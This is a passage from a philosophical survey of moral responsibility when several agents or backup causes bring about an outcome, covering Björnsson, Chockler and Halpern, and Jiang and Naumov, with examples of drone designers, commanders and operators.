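Joint Assassins is also a problem for Fischer and Ravizza's own test. If Charlie had not fired, Betty's bullet would still have killed the president, and the test holds her shot fixed because it actually happened. Applied literally, the test therefore implies that neither assassin is responsible for the death. Fischer and Ravizza say that they designed it for individual responsibility, and suggest that in such cases we might have to "bracket" (set aside) the other shot. Without Betty's shot, the president's death depends on Charlie's.

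Bracketing is a way to find out whether the agent's action was part of a sequence sufficient to produce the result. It does not make Joan responsible for the missile's hitting Washington, because without Elizabeth's launch she would have had no missile to deflect.

We usually don't need bracketing to apply the test to a designer who leaves a flaw in a drone and a commander who sends it out, because the bombing would not have happened without both of them. Suppose, though, that launching the drone requires the consent of any two of three officers, and all three consent. If one had refused, the drone would still have flown, so each officer fails the original test. If we bracket the other two officers' consent, the remaining officer's consent is not enough to launch the drone. The officers clearly launched it together, but neither version of the test explains how any of them is responsible.

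Brown, in *Moral Responsibility and Jointly Determined Consequences*, argues that the account fails in ordinary cases where several causes jointly determine a consequence. Brown also criticises Fischer and Ravizza's counterexamples to a related principle, which states that if no one is responsible for one fact, and no one is responsible for that fact leading to a second, then no one is responsible for the second. Brown argues that the counterexamples, once fully described, depend on consequence-particulars rather than consequence-universals. If so, they give less support to the claim that people can be responsible for a state of affairs that would have come about anyway.

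Even where bracketing works, it does not show how responsible each person is. Fischer and Ravizza say that Charlie is at least partly responsible for the president's death and may be fully, though not solely, responsible. But a sequence is either responsive or not, so their test cannot show whether he is partly or fully responsible. Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, considers theirs the most sophisticated account of responsibility but thinks that partial responsibility for outcomes needs more work.

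## Outcomes that would have happened anyway or took several people

Fischer and Ravizza's test has problems when several people produce a result together, as the makers of most machines do. In *Being implicated*, Björnsson (2021) addresses such cases by asking when it is fitting for people to feel guilt over an outcome and for others to be indignant with them. Indignation can be fitting even if nobody would be justified in expressing it. He leaves aside whether these people deserve punishment or owe compensation, and assumes that they have enough self-control, moral understanding and knowledge. He then asks how a person must be related to the outcome for guilt and indignation to be fitting, and rejects three accounts of this relation before giving his own.

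### Controlling whether it happens, or how

Suppose a small boy, Wiley, suddenly throws a pebble and breaks a window. His big sister Suzy sees that he is about to throw it and does nothing. The owner may fairly be a little indignant with her about the window if Wiley was within her reach, but not if he was too far away. This suggests that responsibility requires *control whether*, meaning control over whether the outcome occurs. Himmelreich's robust tracking control is a stricter version of control whether.

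The case of Backup Billy counts against this. Suzy throws a rock through a neighbour's window. Billy is about to throw one too and holds back only because hers hits. The window would have broken whatever Suzy did, yet the neighbour can be as indignant with her as if Billy had not been there. The Assassin case has the same structure if Jack waits in the crowd with a rifle.

Suzy did start the process that broke the window, from her wish to break it to the flight of the rock. She therefore had *process control*, which people have when they start or direct a process that leads to the outcome. Process control may be enough for responsibility, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. In Billy's Board, Suzy is throwing rocks at a target on a large board, and Billy pulls the board away just as she throws, so the rock breaks the window behind it. Billy seems responsible, although he only removed what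 would have stopped the rock and neither started nor directed its flight.

People can also have process control without being responsible for the outcome. In Redundant Redirection, a runaway train full of dynamite is heading for Rob's handcar. He switches it to a track that leads to a small town, and the explosion there kills several people. Unknown to Rob, the two tracks rejoin further on, so the train would have reached the town anyway. In Redundant Ride, Joe, a taxi driver, drives a mobster to a shop knowing that the mobster plans to break the shopkeeper's arm, and the mobster does so. Any other driver would have taken him there without knowing his plan, and Joe could not safely have warned anyone. Björnsson thinks we can be indignant with Rob for risking lives and with Joe for helping the mobster, but not with either of them for the injuries and deaths.

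He calls Rob's and Joe's cases switching cases because a process was already leading to the outcome and they only changed its route. In a backup case such as Suzy's, another process would have produced the outcome if the person's own had not.

### Happening because of someone

Suzy's action explains why the window is broken, but nothing about Rob explains why the people in the town are dead. *Explanatory control* captures this difference by requiring that the outcome happened because of something morally relevant about the person. Björnsson follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who linked responsibility to attitudes such as resentment, and takes the relevant feature to be that the person cared less than morality requires about what was at stake. The window broke because Suzy did not care enough about her neighbour, and in Billy's Board it broke because Billy did not care enough. But the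 people in the town would have died however much Rob had cared about them.

This may look circular, since we might say that an outcome happened because of someone only when we already hold them responsible. Björnsson replies that we make the same judgements when no one is involved. If a gust of wind blows a sheet of paper off a desk, the paper is on the floor because of that gust, even if another would have done the same seconds later. If a falling branch had switched the train, the deaths would not have happened because of the branch. This answers the charge of circularity well, though he gives no general definition of the explanatory relation and relies on our intuitions about it.

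Explanatory control fails when it takes several people to bring about or prevent an outcome. In Demise, an earthquake traps a man under a beam. Three passers-by, unaware of each other, hear him calling, but the site looks dirty and the weather is bad, so they all walk on and he dies. Any two of them could have moved the beam, but one alone could not have moved it or fetched help. It seems fitting to be indignant with each of them over his death, yet it is not true of any one of them that he died because she did not care enough.

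We could say that he died because the three of them did not care enough, and hold the group responsible. Björnsson accepts that explanation, but points out that our indignation is with the members, not with the group as something further. Culpably contributing part of the cause is also not enough to make someone responsible for the outcome. Suppose Adam knowingly tips a little toxic solvent into a lake. Many others tip in enough to kill the fish many times over, after a normally reliable source has told them that the solvent is harmless. Adam is reckless, but he does not seem responsible for the dead fish. It matters to this judgment that the others were not at fault.

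The fault of others also matters in three cases about Doug, a drug dealer who sells Adele a dangerous drug. The drug makes her psychotic, and she drives off a cliff.

- **Dealer:** Adele had meant to stay off drugs, and buys only because Doug approaches her.
- **Dealer v. Pharmacy:** Adele has a valid prescription and is on her way to collect the same drug when Doug offers it more cheaply.
- **Dealer v. Dealers:** Adele has no prescription and is on her way to buy the drug from other dealers.

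In Dealer, Doug is responsible for her death. But if she was already on her way to the pharmacy, he only changed her route to the drug, as Joe changed the mobster's route to the shop. The same is true if she was on her way to other dealers, so judged by explanatory control, he is not responsible in that case either. Björnsson still thinks we can be indignant with him over her death when the alternative was other dealers, because she could not have got the drug unless somebody had disregarded her safety as he did. Björnsson calls this fungible switching, since other wrongdoers could have replaced Doug. His examples are an engineer who designs part of a land mine and a concentration camp guard, when many others would have taken the job.

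| Case | Control whether? | Process control? | Explanatory control? | Is indignation over the outcome fitting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup Billy (Suzy) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Billy's Board (Billy) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Redundant Redirection (Rob) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Redundant Ride (Joe) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Demise (each passer-by) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Dealer v. Pharmacy (Doug) | No | Yes | No | No |
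| Dealer v. Dealers (Doug) | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### Being implicated

Björnsson concludes that guilt and indignation over a bad outcome are fitting if and only if the person's insufficient care is part of a normal explanation of it. The person is then *implicated* in the outcome. Adele died because she found someone who cared too little to refuse her. Doug was that person, so his lack of care is part of the explanation even though she would have died without him.

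This answer rests on a view of what guilt and indignation are for. Björnsson treats caring as a skill, because people who care about something normally notice chances to protect it and act on them. Like other skills, caring improves with feedback. Someone who feels guilty about an outcome senses that it shows why they should have cared more, and someone who is indignant at them demands that they recognise this. Björnsson (2022) holds more generally that blame naturally belongs in areas of skill, where people have to distinguish results that reflect someone's conduct from results that "just happen".

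He distinguishes three ways in which lack of care can help explain an outcome. A man carelessly breaks a glass while washing up. A woman cannot pay for car repairs because she has repeatedly failed to save, although saving on any one occasion would not have been enough. Children raid their parents' sweets while the babysitter is not paying attention, but if he had been, they would soon have had another chance. The sweets are gone because he was inattentive at some moment, not because he was inattentive at that particular one. Demise resembles the woman's failure to save, and Dealer v. Dealers resembles the babysitter's inattention, except that the fault is spread across different people.

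Björnsson's answer is vague at an important point, because he gives no general account of what it is to be involved in an explanation, and the idea of a lesson does not settle every case. Rob could surely learn something from the deaths in the town, and we have to rely on an intuition about explanation to say that they are not a *direct* lesson for him. Björnsson also leaves open whether someone who joins a team committing genocide, but never has to do anything, is implicated in the killings. Similarly, if a large company's careless attitude to testing explains a fatal accident, it is unclear whether this implicates an employee who shared the attitude but worked on another product.

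In *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023) hold that a person is responsible for an outcome only if their insufficient care caused it. They define causing with two conditions. First, an unbroken process, which can include omissions, must connect the lack of care to the outcome. Second, the lack of care must have made the outcome more secure, meaning that more would have had to be different for the outcome not to occur. Under the first condition, the employee who worked on another product would probably not be responsible for the accident.

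In Backup Billy, the window would have survived only if both Suzy and Billy had cared more. If Suzy had already cared enough, only Billy would have had to care more. So Suzy's lack of care made the breaking more secure, even though the window would have broken anyway. Billy's lack of care also made it more secure, but no process connects his lack of care to the broken window. When the tracks lead to the same place, as they do for Rob, the person at the switch doesn't make the deaths any more secure.

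Gunnemyr and Touborg apply this to three boat owners, Ann, Beth and Claire, who keep using a toxic paint until the ecosystem of their lake collapses. The ecosystem would have survived if any two of them had changed paint. Ann might say that her lack of care made no difference, given that Beth and Claire did not care. Under Björnsson's account, she can say that the lake did not collapse because of her, but she is still implicated. Gunnemyr and Touborg think her lack of care was a cause. They point out that Beth and Claire could defend themselves the same way, which would leave the collapse without an adequate explanation. Each defence also treats the speaker's attitude as something that could have been different and the other two as fixed, so nobody could accept all three from a single point of view. This second argument is stronger because it does not depend on wanting to find somebody to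 blame.

### When another firm would have built it

Ann's defence is close to a common excuse, that someone else would have done it anyway. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, found evidence that people consider replaceability when they judge responsibility. In three experiments, they described villages where building a ship took a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor, and asked participants how responsible each was for the finished ship. Participants judged workers less responsible the easier they would have been to replace. The ships were all successes, and the study was about causal contributions, not moral blame, so it helps explain the excuse's appeal but does not show that the excuse is a good one.

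Suppose a firm supplies targeting software for a drone and skips an inexpensive test that would have shown that the software cannot recognise a surrender. The drone bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The firm argues, correctly, that a rival would otherwise have won the contract and skipped the test too.

If responsibility requires control over whether an outcome happens, the firm's excuse works for the general outcome that the drone wrongly bombs some surrendering soldiers. It may fail for the particular outcome that the drone bombs this column, because the rival's software would probably have made different mistakes. The firm would then escape responsibility for selling a dangerous product but be responsible for who happened to die, which is the wrong way round. The rival could have used the same excuse if it had won the contract.

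Process control has the opposite fault, in that the excuse would always fail, even if the rival would have done nothing wrong and the same soldiers would have died. Yet a manager who deleted a safety check from someone else's software could escape responsibility without needing an excuse, because he only removed an obstacle, as Billy did with the board.

With explanatory control, whether a firm can excuse itself by saying the bombing would have happened anyway depends on who began the project. If the army had already decided to buy such a drone and was only choosing a supplier, the firm only changed how the bombing came about, so the excuse succeeds. If the firm invented the drone and persuaded the army to buy it while a rival was preparing the same proposal, the rival was a backup and the excuse fails. It is hard to believe that responsibility for the deaths depends on whether the army or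 the firm first proposed the purchase.

On Björnsson's account the excuse fails either way, because the army could have received the software in that state only if some supplier had been careless. The excuse can succeed if the replacement would have been innocent. Suppose both firms use the same camera, only this firm knows of a hidden fault in it, and the army has already decided to buy. The rival would then have supplied the same faulty drone without doing anything wrong. The firm would be to blame for selling a product it knew was faulty, but not for the deaths.

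Even this excuse fails if the firm knew about the fault and could safely have prevented the bombing by warning the army. In that case the soldiers died because the firm kept quiet, and what the rival would have built is irrelevant. Joe could not safely have warned the shopkeeper, but a firm that knows about a fault can usually tell the army, so the excuse will seldom succeed for such a firm. Where it does succeed, the firm may still have to pay compensation, since Björnsson allows that Joe might owe something towards the shopkeeper's injuries.

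An engineer has a different defence if she takes a job to make a drone safer than her replacement would have made it. She claims that she did care enough, which would justify what she did.

### When another operator would have pressed the button

An operator sees the soldiers' white flag on a screen and approves the strike anyway. The operator's excuse is that a colleague at the next desk would otherwise have approved it. Like the firm's excuse, this succeeds if responsibility requires control whether and fails if it requires process control. If responsibility requires explanatory control, the excuse fails when the strike begins only if someone approves it, because the colleague is then a backup like Billy. But if headquarters had already settled on the strike and needed only someone on duty to press the button, the operator looks more like Joe, and the excuse succeeds.

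Björnsson's account avoids this awkward distinction if the colleague would also have seen the flag and ignored it, because the operator is then implicated however we describe the case. But if the colleague's screen did not show the flag, she would have approved the strike innocently, and the distinction matters again. The excuse then fails if she was a backup. It can succeed if headquarters had already set the strike in motion, but only if telling her or headquarters about the flag would have changed nothing.

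The replacement may also be a machine, as when the drone would have fired by itself if the operator had refused. The example of the two gusts of wind suggests that the operator is still responsible even if the backup is not a person. Gunnemyr and Touborg's account is less clear. They require us to consider that anyone who cared too little might have cared enough, but they leave open whether we must consider that a machine might have failed. If we ignore that possibility, the operator's lack of care made the deaths no more secure, and the excuse succeeds. Operators would then have a better excuse the more reliably their weapons fired without them, which is a strong reason to count possible failures. But if an unstoppable countdown was already running and the operator only brought the strike forward by a few seconds, the case is closer to Rob's and the excuse is better.

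Operators may also fail to press a button that would prevent harm. Sartorio's *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* introduced such a case to argue that people can be responsible for things they did not cause. Two employees must press emergency buttons at the same moment to seal a chemical leak. Neither does, and there is an explosion for which both seem responsible. But if the second button is automatic and has jammed, the employee who fails to press the first does not seem responsible for the explosion.

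Whittle (2017), in *Responsibility in Context*, agrees with both verdicts but thinks the important difference is whether there was a serious possibility of the other button being pressed, not whether a person or a machine would press it. If the automatic button had a 30% chance of working right up to the explosion, an employee who did nothing made the explosion more likely and may be responsible for it. An employee who knew for certain that a human colleague would never press the other button would have no reason to press either, and would not be responsible, just as if that button were jammed. It is not enough that the colleague was hopelessly lazy, because pressing the button was part of the job.

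Björnsson's account supports the same verdicts, since two people's lack of care explains the explosion in one case and only a jam explains it in the other. But it also suggests that the cause of the jam matters. If a technician carelessly skipped the button's maintenance, the explosion again happened because two people did not care enough, and the employee is implicated along with the technician. The excuse that the safety system was broken anyway therefore works if the fault was bad luck, but not if someone else's neglect caused it.

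## Measuring responsibility with causal models and games

Björnsson's account can show that each of several people is implicated in an outcome, but not how responsible each is. Computer scientists have proposed ways to measure degrees of responsibility. They have also defined responsibility precisely enough to work out what changes when one person cannot see what another has chosen, as often happens when one person builds a system and another runs it.

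### Degrees of responsibility

Suppose Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, since he would also have won 10–1, yet it seems wrong to say that none of the votes caused his victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, ask for the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular vote. If that number is k, the voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1).

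At 11–0, five of the other voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5. This voter could then reverse it, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the actual result is 6–5, each majority voter could have reversed it alone, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. The five who voted for Mr G have a degree of 0 because their votes did not cause his opponent's victory.

To apply the definition, we need a causal model, which represents the situation with variables and equations that describe how those variables depend on each other. In the model, we change some of the choices other people made. With those changes in place, the outcome must still occur if the person being assessed acts as they actually did, and must not occur if they act differently.

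This measure gives an answer in two cases where Fischer and Ravizza's test had difficulty. When three officers all consent to a launch that needs only two of them, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one of the others would have to refuse before that officer's consent was needed. Two assassins who each fire a fatal bullet also have a degree of 1/2.

The voters' degrees add up to 11/6 at 11–0 and to 6 at 6–5, so degrees of responsibility are not shares of a fixed total. They measure how critical each person was, which can differ greatly from how badly each person behaved. If 100 officers all order a launch that any one of them could have ordered alone, each has a degree of 1/100, however much they wanted it. Chockler and Halpern suggest that engineers could use the same measure to check that a system does not depend too heavily on any one component. Spare components make a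 machine safer, but it would be strange if a wrongdoer became less responsible because others did the same wrong.

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, criticise the measure because it depends only on the smallest responsible group to which a person belongs. In their example, players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible, and so are players 2 and 3. All three players have a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. They prefer the Shapley value. To calculate it, players are added to a group one at a time, in every possible order, and each player's value is the fraction of orders in which adding them makes the group responsible. If no player is responsible alone and players 1 and 2 are not jointly responsible, player 3 gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees, these values are shares that add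 up to 1.

The result also depends on the model. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and hers hits first. If the model contains only the two throws and the broken bottle, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hits, Billy's degree is 0. Suzy's is 1 if we may consider a situation in which she does not throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock still misses, and 1/2 if we rule that situation out as unreasonable. Someone has to decide which situations count, as with Himmelreich's definition of control.

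### Degrees of blame

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility, given the situations they thought possible before acting. It is the average of the degrees in those situations, weighted by each situation's probability.

Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

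A commander who orders a mission with a 1% chance of a wrongful strike has a degree of blame of 0.01. If the strike happens, the commander's degree of responsibility is 1, because the strike would not have happened without the order. Himmelreich thinks the commander is responsible for taking the risk, and the degree of blame comes close to measuring this because it is 0.01 whether or not the strike happens. But the degree of blame would be the same for a pointless mission as for one that protected a village.

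The degree of blame also depends on which beliefs we use. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The degree of blame is 0 if we use what the doctor actually believed. A lawyer might reply that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree is high if we use what the doctor would have believed with that information. Chockler and Halpern can calculate both numbers, but choosing between them requires a view about what doctors ought to find out.

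### The power to prevent harm

A different approach treats a group decision as a game and asks what each player had the power to prevent. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, consider people who each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier ones did. Someone is responsible for a harm if:

1. the harm occurs, and
2. given what the earlier people did, there was something this person could have done that would have prevented the harm whatever the later people did.

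If everyone acts at once, the action would have to prevent the harm whatever all the others did.

The definition interprets the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. Jiang and Naumov take the principle from Frankfurt, although he stated it to argue against it. In the Assassin case, Jack's device would have made Sam shoot the mayor anyway, so by this definition Sam is not responsible for the fact that the mayor was shot.

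Like guidance control, this definition can make the drone's commander responsible for the bombing of this particular column, though only if nobody else could have bombed it.

In other cases the game definition is much stricter than Chockler and Halpern's. When eleven people vote at once and the result is 6–5, Chockler and Halpern give each majority voter a degree of responsibility of 1. But none of these voters could have guaranteed a different result, because the others might have voted differently too. Chockler and Halpern start from what the others actually did and change as little as possible, whereas the game definition allows the others to do anything.

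The game definition can produce a result that is hard to accept. Suppose 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish in a river, and two factories, A and B, each have 20 kg. They decide at the same time whether to dump it. A dumps its pollutant, B does not, and the fish die. A could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, because B might have dumped its pollutant too. Under the game definition, A is therefore not responsible, although it killed the fish alone.

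### Gaps and diffusion

Jiang and Naumov say that a decision procedure has a gap if harm can occur with no individual responsible for it, and diffusion if two or more people can be responsible for the same harm. The table shows what happens when both factories dump everything they have at the same time.

| Factory A has | Factory B has | Who could have guaranteed that the fish lived? | Degree of responsibility, A and B |
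|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A | 1 and 0 |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | A and B (diffusion) | 1 and 1 |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Neither (gap) | 1/2 and 1/2 |

This kind of gap can arise without a machine, so it is different from the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe. If we count a drone as a player, the gap could even disappear, because the drone's power to hold fire would make it "responsible". Jiang and Naumov avoid this by suggesting that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

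They regard diffusion of responsibility as a fault because people may blame each other or leave it to someone else to act. That is a good reason to design procedures that avoid it, but diffusion does not make anyone less responsible. If either of two factories could have saved the fish, each can fairly be asked why it did not.

Having people act in order can close a responsibility gap. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in matching costumes, and each can wear red, white or blue. Suppose all three wear different colours. If they chose separately, no one could have guaranteed a match, so no one is responsible. If Ann chose first, then Bob, then Charles, either man could have matched her, so both are responsible, which is a case of diffusion. If Ann chose last, she alone is responsible, because she could have matched one of the men.

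Deciding in sequence does not always prevent a responsibility gap. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses clemency to an innocent prisoner, the governor cannot overrule it, but if the board had agreed, the governor could still have refused. Neither could have guaranteed the prisoner's life, so neither is responsible under a definition that requires that ability. Jiang and Naumov point out that if both refuse, each has done something that guaranteed the execution. Both would then be responsible under a definition based on guaranteeing the outcome, which seems closer to the truth.

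Jiang and Naumov's main theorems are about how hard it is to check a procedure for these faults. With 30 people who each have two options, a table of every combination would have more than a billion entries, so they describe the procedure by a formula instead. Ruling out gaps requires checking that, for every combination of choices that ends in harm, some person had an option that would have prevented it for every choice the later people could make. The alternation between "every" and "some" makes this difficult. Ruling out diffusion involves one fewer alternation. They prove that each problem is as hard as any of its type, so no method will be fast in all cases unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false.

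Ruling out both gaps and diffusion is only as hard as ruling out diffusion alone. In a procedure with neither fault, once a person has the power to guarantee safety, that person's choice settles whether harm occurs. This property is easier to check than the absence of gaps alone.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, study yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far. They define a gap as a result, good or bad, for which no one is responsible. They prove that a procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", which means that every possible course of the decision includes a point at which one person could secure either result. In their example, a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee. The dean is responsible even if the committee decides, because the dean could have settled it either way. No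 committee member is responsible, since each has only one vote.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that when people act in turn and see all earlier choices, a procedure without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship. With only two people, one must have complete power from the start. Jiang and Naumov consider only responsibility for harm, and find many more procedures that avoid both faults.

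### Being responsible for a gap

When no one is responsible for a harm, someone may still be responsible for that lack of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. A reviewer who was assigned the paper is responsible. If the chair never assigned it, no reviewer is responsible, but the chair is responsible for there being no responsible reviewer, which they call second-order responsibility.

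Suppose three factories, A, B and C, decide in that order whether to dump pollutant, and each has enough to kill the fish. If only C dumps, C is responsible in the ordinary way. If A does not dump but B does, there is a responsibility gap, because B could not have stopped C from killing the fish, and C could not undo what B had done. But if B had not dumped, C would have been responsible for any harm, so B has second-order responsibility. If A dumps, neither B nor C can close the gap, and A has third-order responsibility.

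Jiang and Naumov prove that when n people each act once, in order, and see the earlier choices, someone is responsible at order n or lower for any harm that occurs and could have been avoided. Checking whether a given order is enough becomes harder with each higher order.

The usual alternative is to hold a group responsible, normally the smallest one that could have prevented the harm. If A holds back but B and C both dump, that group is B and C. Jiang and Naumov prefer to single out B, because a group's members can keep blaming each other.

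The theorem guarantees less than it seems to. If A dumps its pollutant and the others do not, A is responsible only for failing to ensure that somebody would be responsible, but surely A's main fault is that it poisoned the river. Second-order responsibility fits Sparrow's complaint better, because he objects to sending out a weapon when nobody could answer for what it does, and the person who sends it may well be responsible for sending it under those conditions.

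### A designer and an operator

Suppose a designer chooses setting A or B for a machine, and an operator later chooses A or B on the control panel. If the settings differ, the machine injures someone.

If the operator sees the designer's choice, he can match it and guarantee safety. The designer can't guarantee safety, because he might choose the other setting whatever she does. If the settings differ, the operator alone is responsible, so there is neither a gap nor diffusion. This agrees with Naumov and Tao's theorem about two people, because an operator who sees the designer's setting has complete power over whether the settings match.

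If neither party sees the other's choice, neither could have guaranteed safety, and there is a responsibility gap. One of the operator's two options would have matched the other party's choice and prevented the injury, but he couldn't know which. Naumov and Tao use a similar example, a game in which Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob picks one. Bob could have picked the straw he wanted, but it would be unfair to blame him for not doing so when he couldn't tell the straws apart. They therefore require, for blame, that a person knew which action would have prevented the result. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) contains the same requirement.

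So hiding the setting relieves the operator of responsibility without making the designer responsible for the injury. Chockler and Halpern's measures give different results. Suppose that when the setting is hidden, the designer and the operator each think the other is equally likely to choose A or B, and that when it is visible, the designer expects the operator to match it 99 times out of 100. The table covers the case where the settings differ and someone is injured.

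| | Setting visible | Setting hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Who could knowingly have guaranteed safety? | Operator | Neither |
| Designer's degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Operator's degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Designer's degree of blame | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Operator's degree of blame | 1 | 0.5 |

The designer and the operator could each have prevented the injury by choosing differently while the other's choice stayed the same, so both always have a degree of responsibility of 1. Hiding the setting lowers the operator's degree of blame but raises the designer's. This is a better result than a responsibility gap, because a designer should not be able to make responsibility disappear by hiding a dangerous setting.

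We can also treat hiding the setting as a choice in the game. Revealing it would not have guaranteed safety, but would have guaranteed that someone was responsible for any injury. The designer therefore seems to have second-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov's theorem assumes that everyone sees the earlier choices, so it does not strictly cover this case, but the reasoning is the same. If the designer could also have made the machine refuse to start when the settings differed, she could have guaranteed safety herself and would be responsible for the injury in the ordinary way.

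Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, offer another reason to blame a designer who keeps quiet. They discuss the murder of Tatiana Tarasoff in California in 1969. The killer had told a psychiatrist at his university that he intended to murder her. Her parents could have saved her by taking her away at the right time, but they did not know when that was. The university could estimate it, so it knew how the parents could have prevented her death. They define a kind of blame for people who know how someone else could prevent a harm that then occurs. The designer fits this definition because she knew which setting the operator needed to choose. However, the definition does not depend on whether she told him, so it would also apply to a designer whose warning he ignored.

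### What the models leave out

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. They say that President Truman was clearly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally also requires asking what else he could have done and what would have followed. The game definition does consider alternatives, but only whether they would have prevented the harm, not their drawbacks. Under this definition, an operator who chooses the wrong setting to hurt someone is no more responsible than one who sees the right setting and carelessly chooses the wrong one. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018) mentions coercion as a further difficulty. If a bully forces Kurt to take someone's lunch, Kurt counts as responsible because he could still have refused.

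The definition also leaves out duties. Jiang and Naumov describe a driver who brakes at a yellow light and is hit from behind by a lorry that could not have stopped in time. Only the driver who braked could still have avoided the collision, by driving on, so he alone is responsible under the definition. But he was trying to obey the law, and the lorry driver may have been following too closely. Starting the game a minute earlier, when the lorry driver could still have kept a safe distance, might change the result, and the definition does not specify when the game should start.

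Reasonable expectations matter in the same way. Suppose a manual states that the designer always uses setting A, but she secretly uses B. The operator follows the manual, chooses A, and someone is injured. There is a gap under the game definition, just as if both had chosen at random. The degree of blame is a better measure here. If the operator was 99% sure that the designer had used A, and she was 99% sure that he would follow the manual, his degree of blame is 0.01 and hers is 0.99.

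But suppose the designer uses A as promised, and the operator, who has not read the manual, guesses B. His degree of blame is only 0.5 based on what he believed, but 0.99 based on what he would have believed if he had read the manual. The higher number is the right one only if he had a duty to read the manual.

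## Tracing responsibility back to earlier choices

An operator who has never read the manual may have no way of knowing which setting is safe when he has to choose one. If he chooses an unsafe setting and someone is injured, and he is still to blame, it is because he could have read the manual earlier. This is a case of tracing, because his responsibility rests on an earlier choice that was under his control.

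### The drunk driver

The standard example of tracing is a drunk driver. In Fischer and Tognazzini's *The Truth about Tracing* (2009), Dan gets drunk at a party and drives home. His reflexes are so impaired that he cannot avoid running over a pedestrian. He is still responsible because he meets both conditions for tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. He had control over whether he got drunk, and he could reasonably have been expected to know what might follow.

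Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice seems well suited to people who start a system and then cannot intervene. Suppose the drone is out of contact when it bombs the surrendering soldiers. The commander cannot save them then, just as Dan cannot save the pedestrian, but the commander could have kept the drone at base.

The comparison is not exact, because Dan is still driving when he hits the pedestrian, while the commander does nothing at the time of the bombing. An archer cannot call back an arrow either, but we don't need tracing to hold the archer responsible for where it lands. We treat the hit as a consequence of the shot, and we could likewise treat the bombing as a consequence of the order. Tracing is more useful when someone still has a task to perform while the system is running. Suppose an operator should recall the drone but misreads the display because she skipped her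 training. She cannot do better now, but she could have attended the training. In both cases, responsibility depends heavily on what the person could foresee when making the earlier choice.

### An objection about foresight

The philosopher Manuel Vargas has argued that people often could not have foreseen the later outcome when they made the earlier choice. In one of his examples, Jeff, a rude middle manager, lays off a group of long-standing employees in a despicable way. At 15, Jeff deliberately became a jerk because he had come to believe that only jerks were successful with girls. He seems responsible for how he treats the employees, and if he can no longer behave differently, that responsibility must trace back to his decision at 15. But no 15-year-old could reasonably have foreseen that this decision would affect how he laid people off as an adult.

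If there are many such cases, we have to revise or abandon tracing, relax the foresight requirement, or accept that people are responsible much less often than we usually think.

Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff has lost control, since people can act without reflecting and still be able to act differently. The same is true of an operator who approves a machine's recommendations out of habit. But their main reply is that Jeff did not have to foresee this particular event. We can describe what he did more or less generally, and we can do the same for the drone's commander:

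| Description | Jeff | The commander |
|---|---|---|
| Very specific | He lays off these employees on this day in this manner | The drone bombs this column on this day |
| More general | He lays off some employees in a despicable manner | The drone bombs some soldiers who are surrendering |
| Very general | He treats some people badly | The drone attacks some people it should not |

Fischer and Tognazzini think it is too much to expect the young Jeff to foresee even that he would one day lay people off. For them, it is enough that he could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly if he became a jerk.

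Himmelreich also thinks general foresight is enough, but he holds the commander responsible only for taking a risk. Fischer and Tognazzini go further: they hold Jeff responsible for how he treated these employees. If they are right, a commander who knew only that the drone would sometimes attack the wrong people can be responsible for the bombing of this column.

People do not have to foresee that the outcome will happen, either. In another of Vargas's cases, Ruben comes home from a football game after a few beers and throws his four-year-old niece into the air, as he always does. He fails to catch her, and she breaks her leg. Fischer and Tognazzini accept that he could not have foreseen that he would drop her this time, but he should have known that he might. They admit that "might" has to mean more than a bare possibility, but do not say how much more.

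### How general is too general?

Almost any decision might lead to something bad, so tracing needs a limit on how general the foreseen outcome can be. Fischer and Tognazzini consider the worry that everyone can foresee offending somebody some day. They are inclined to accept that people who offend someone by accident are responsible for it, but add that these people may not be to blame. This distinction suits a deployer who knew only that some errors would occur. Others could ask the commander to explain the bombing without assuming that the commander was at fault, though the distinction does not settle when blame would be fitting.

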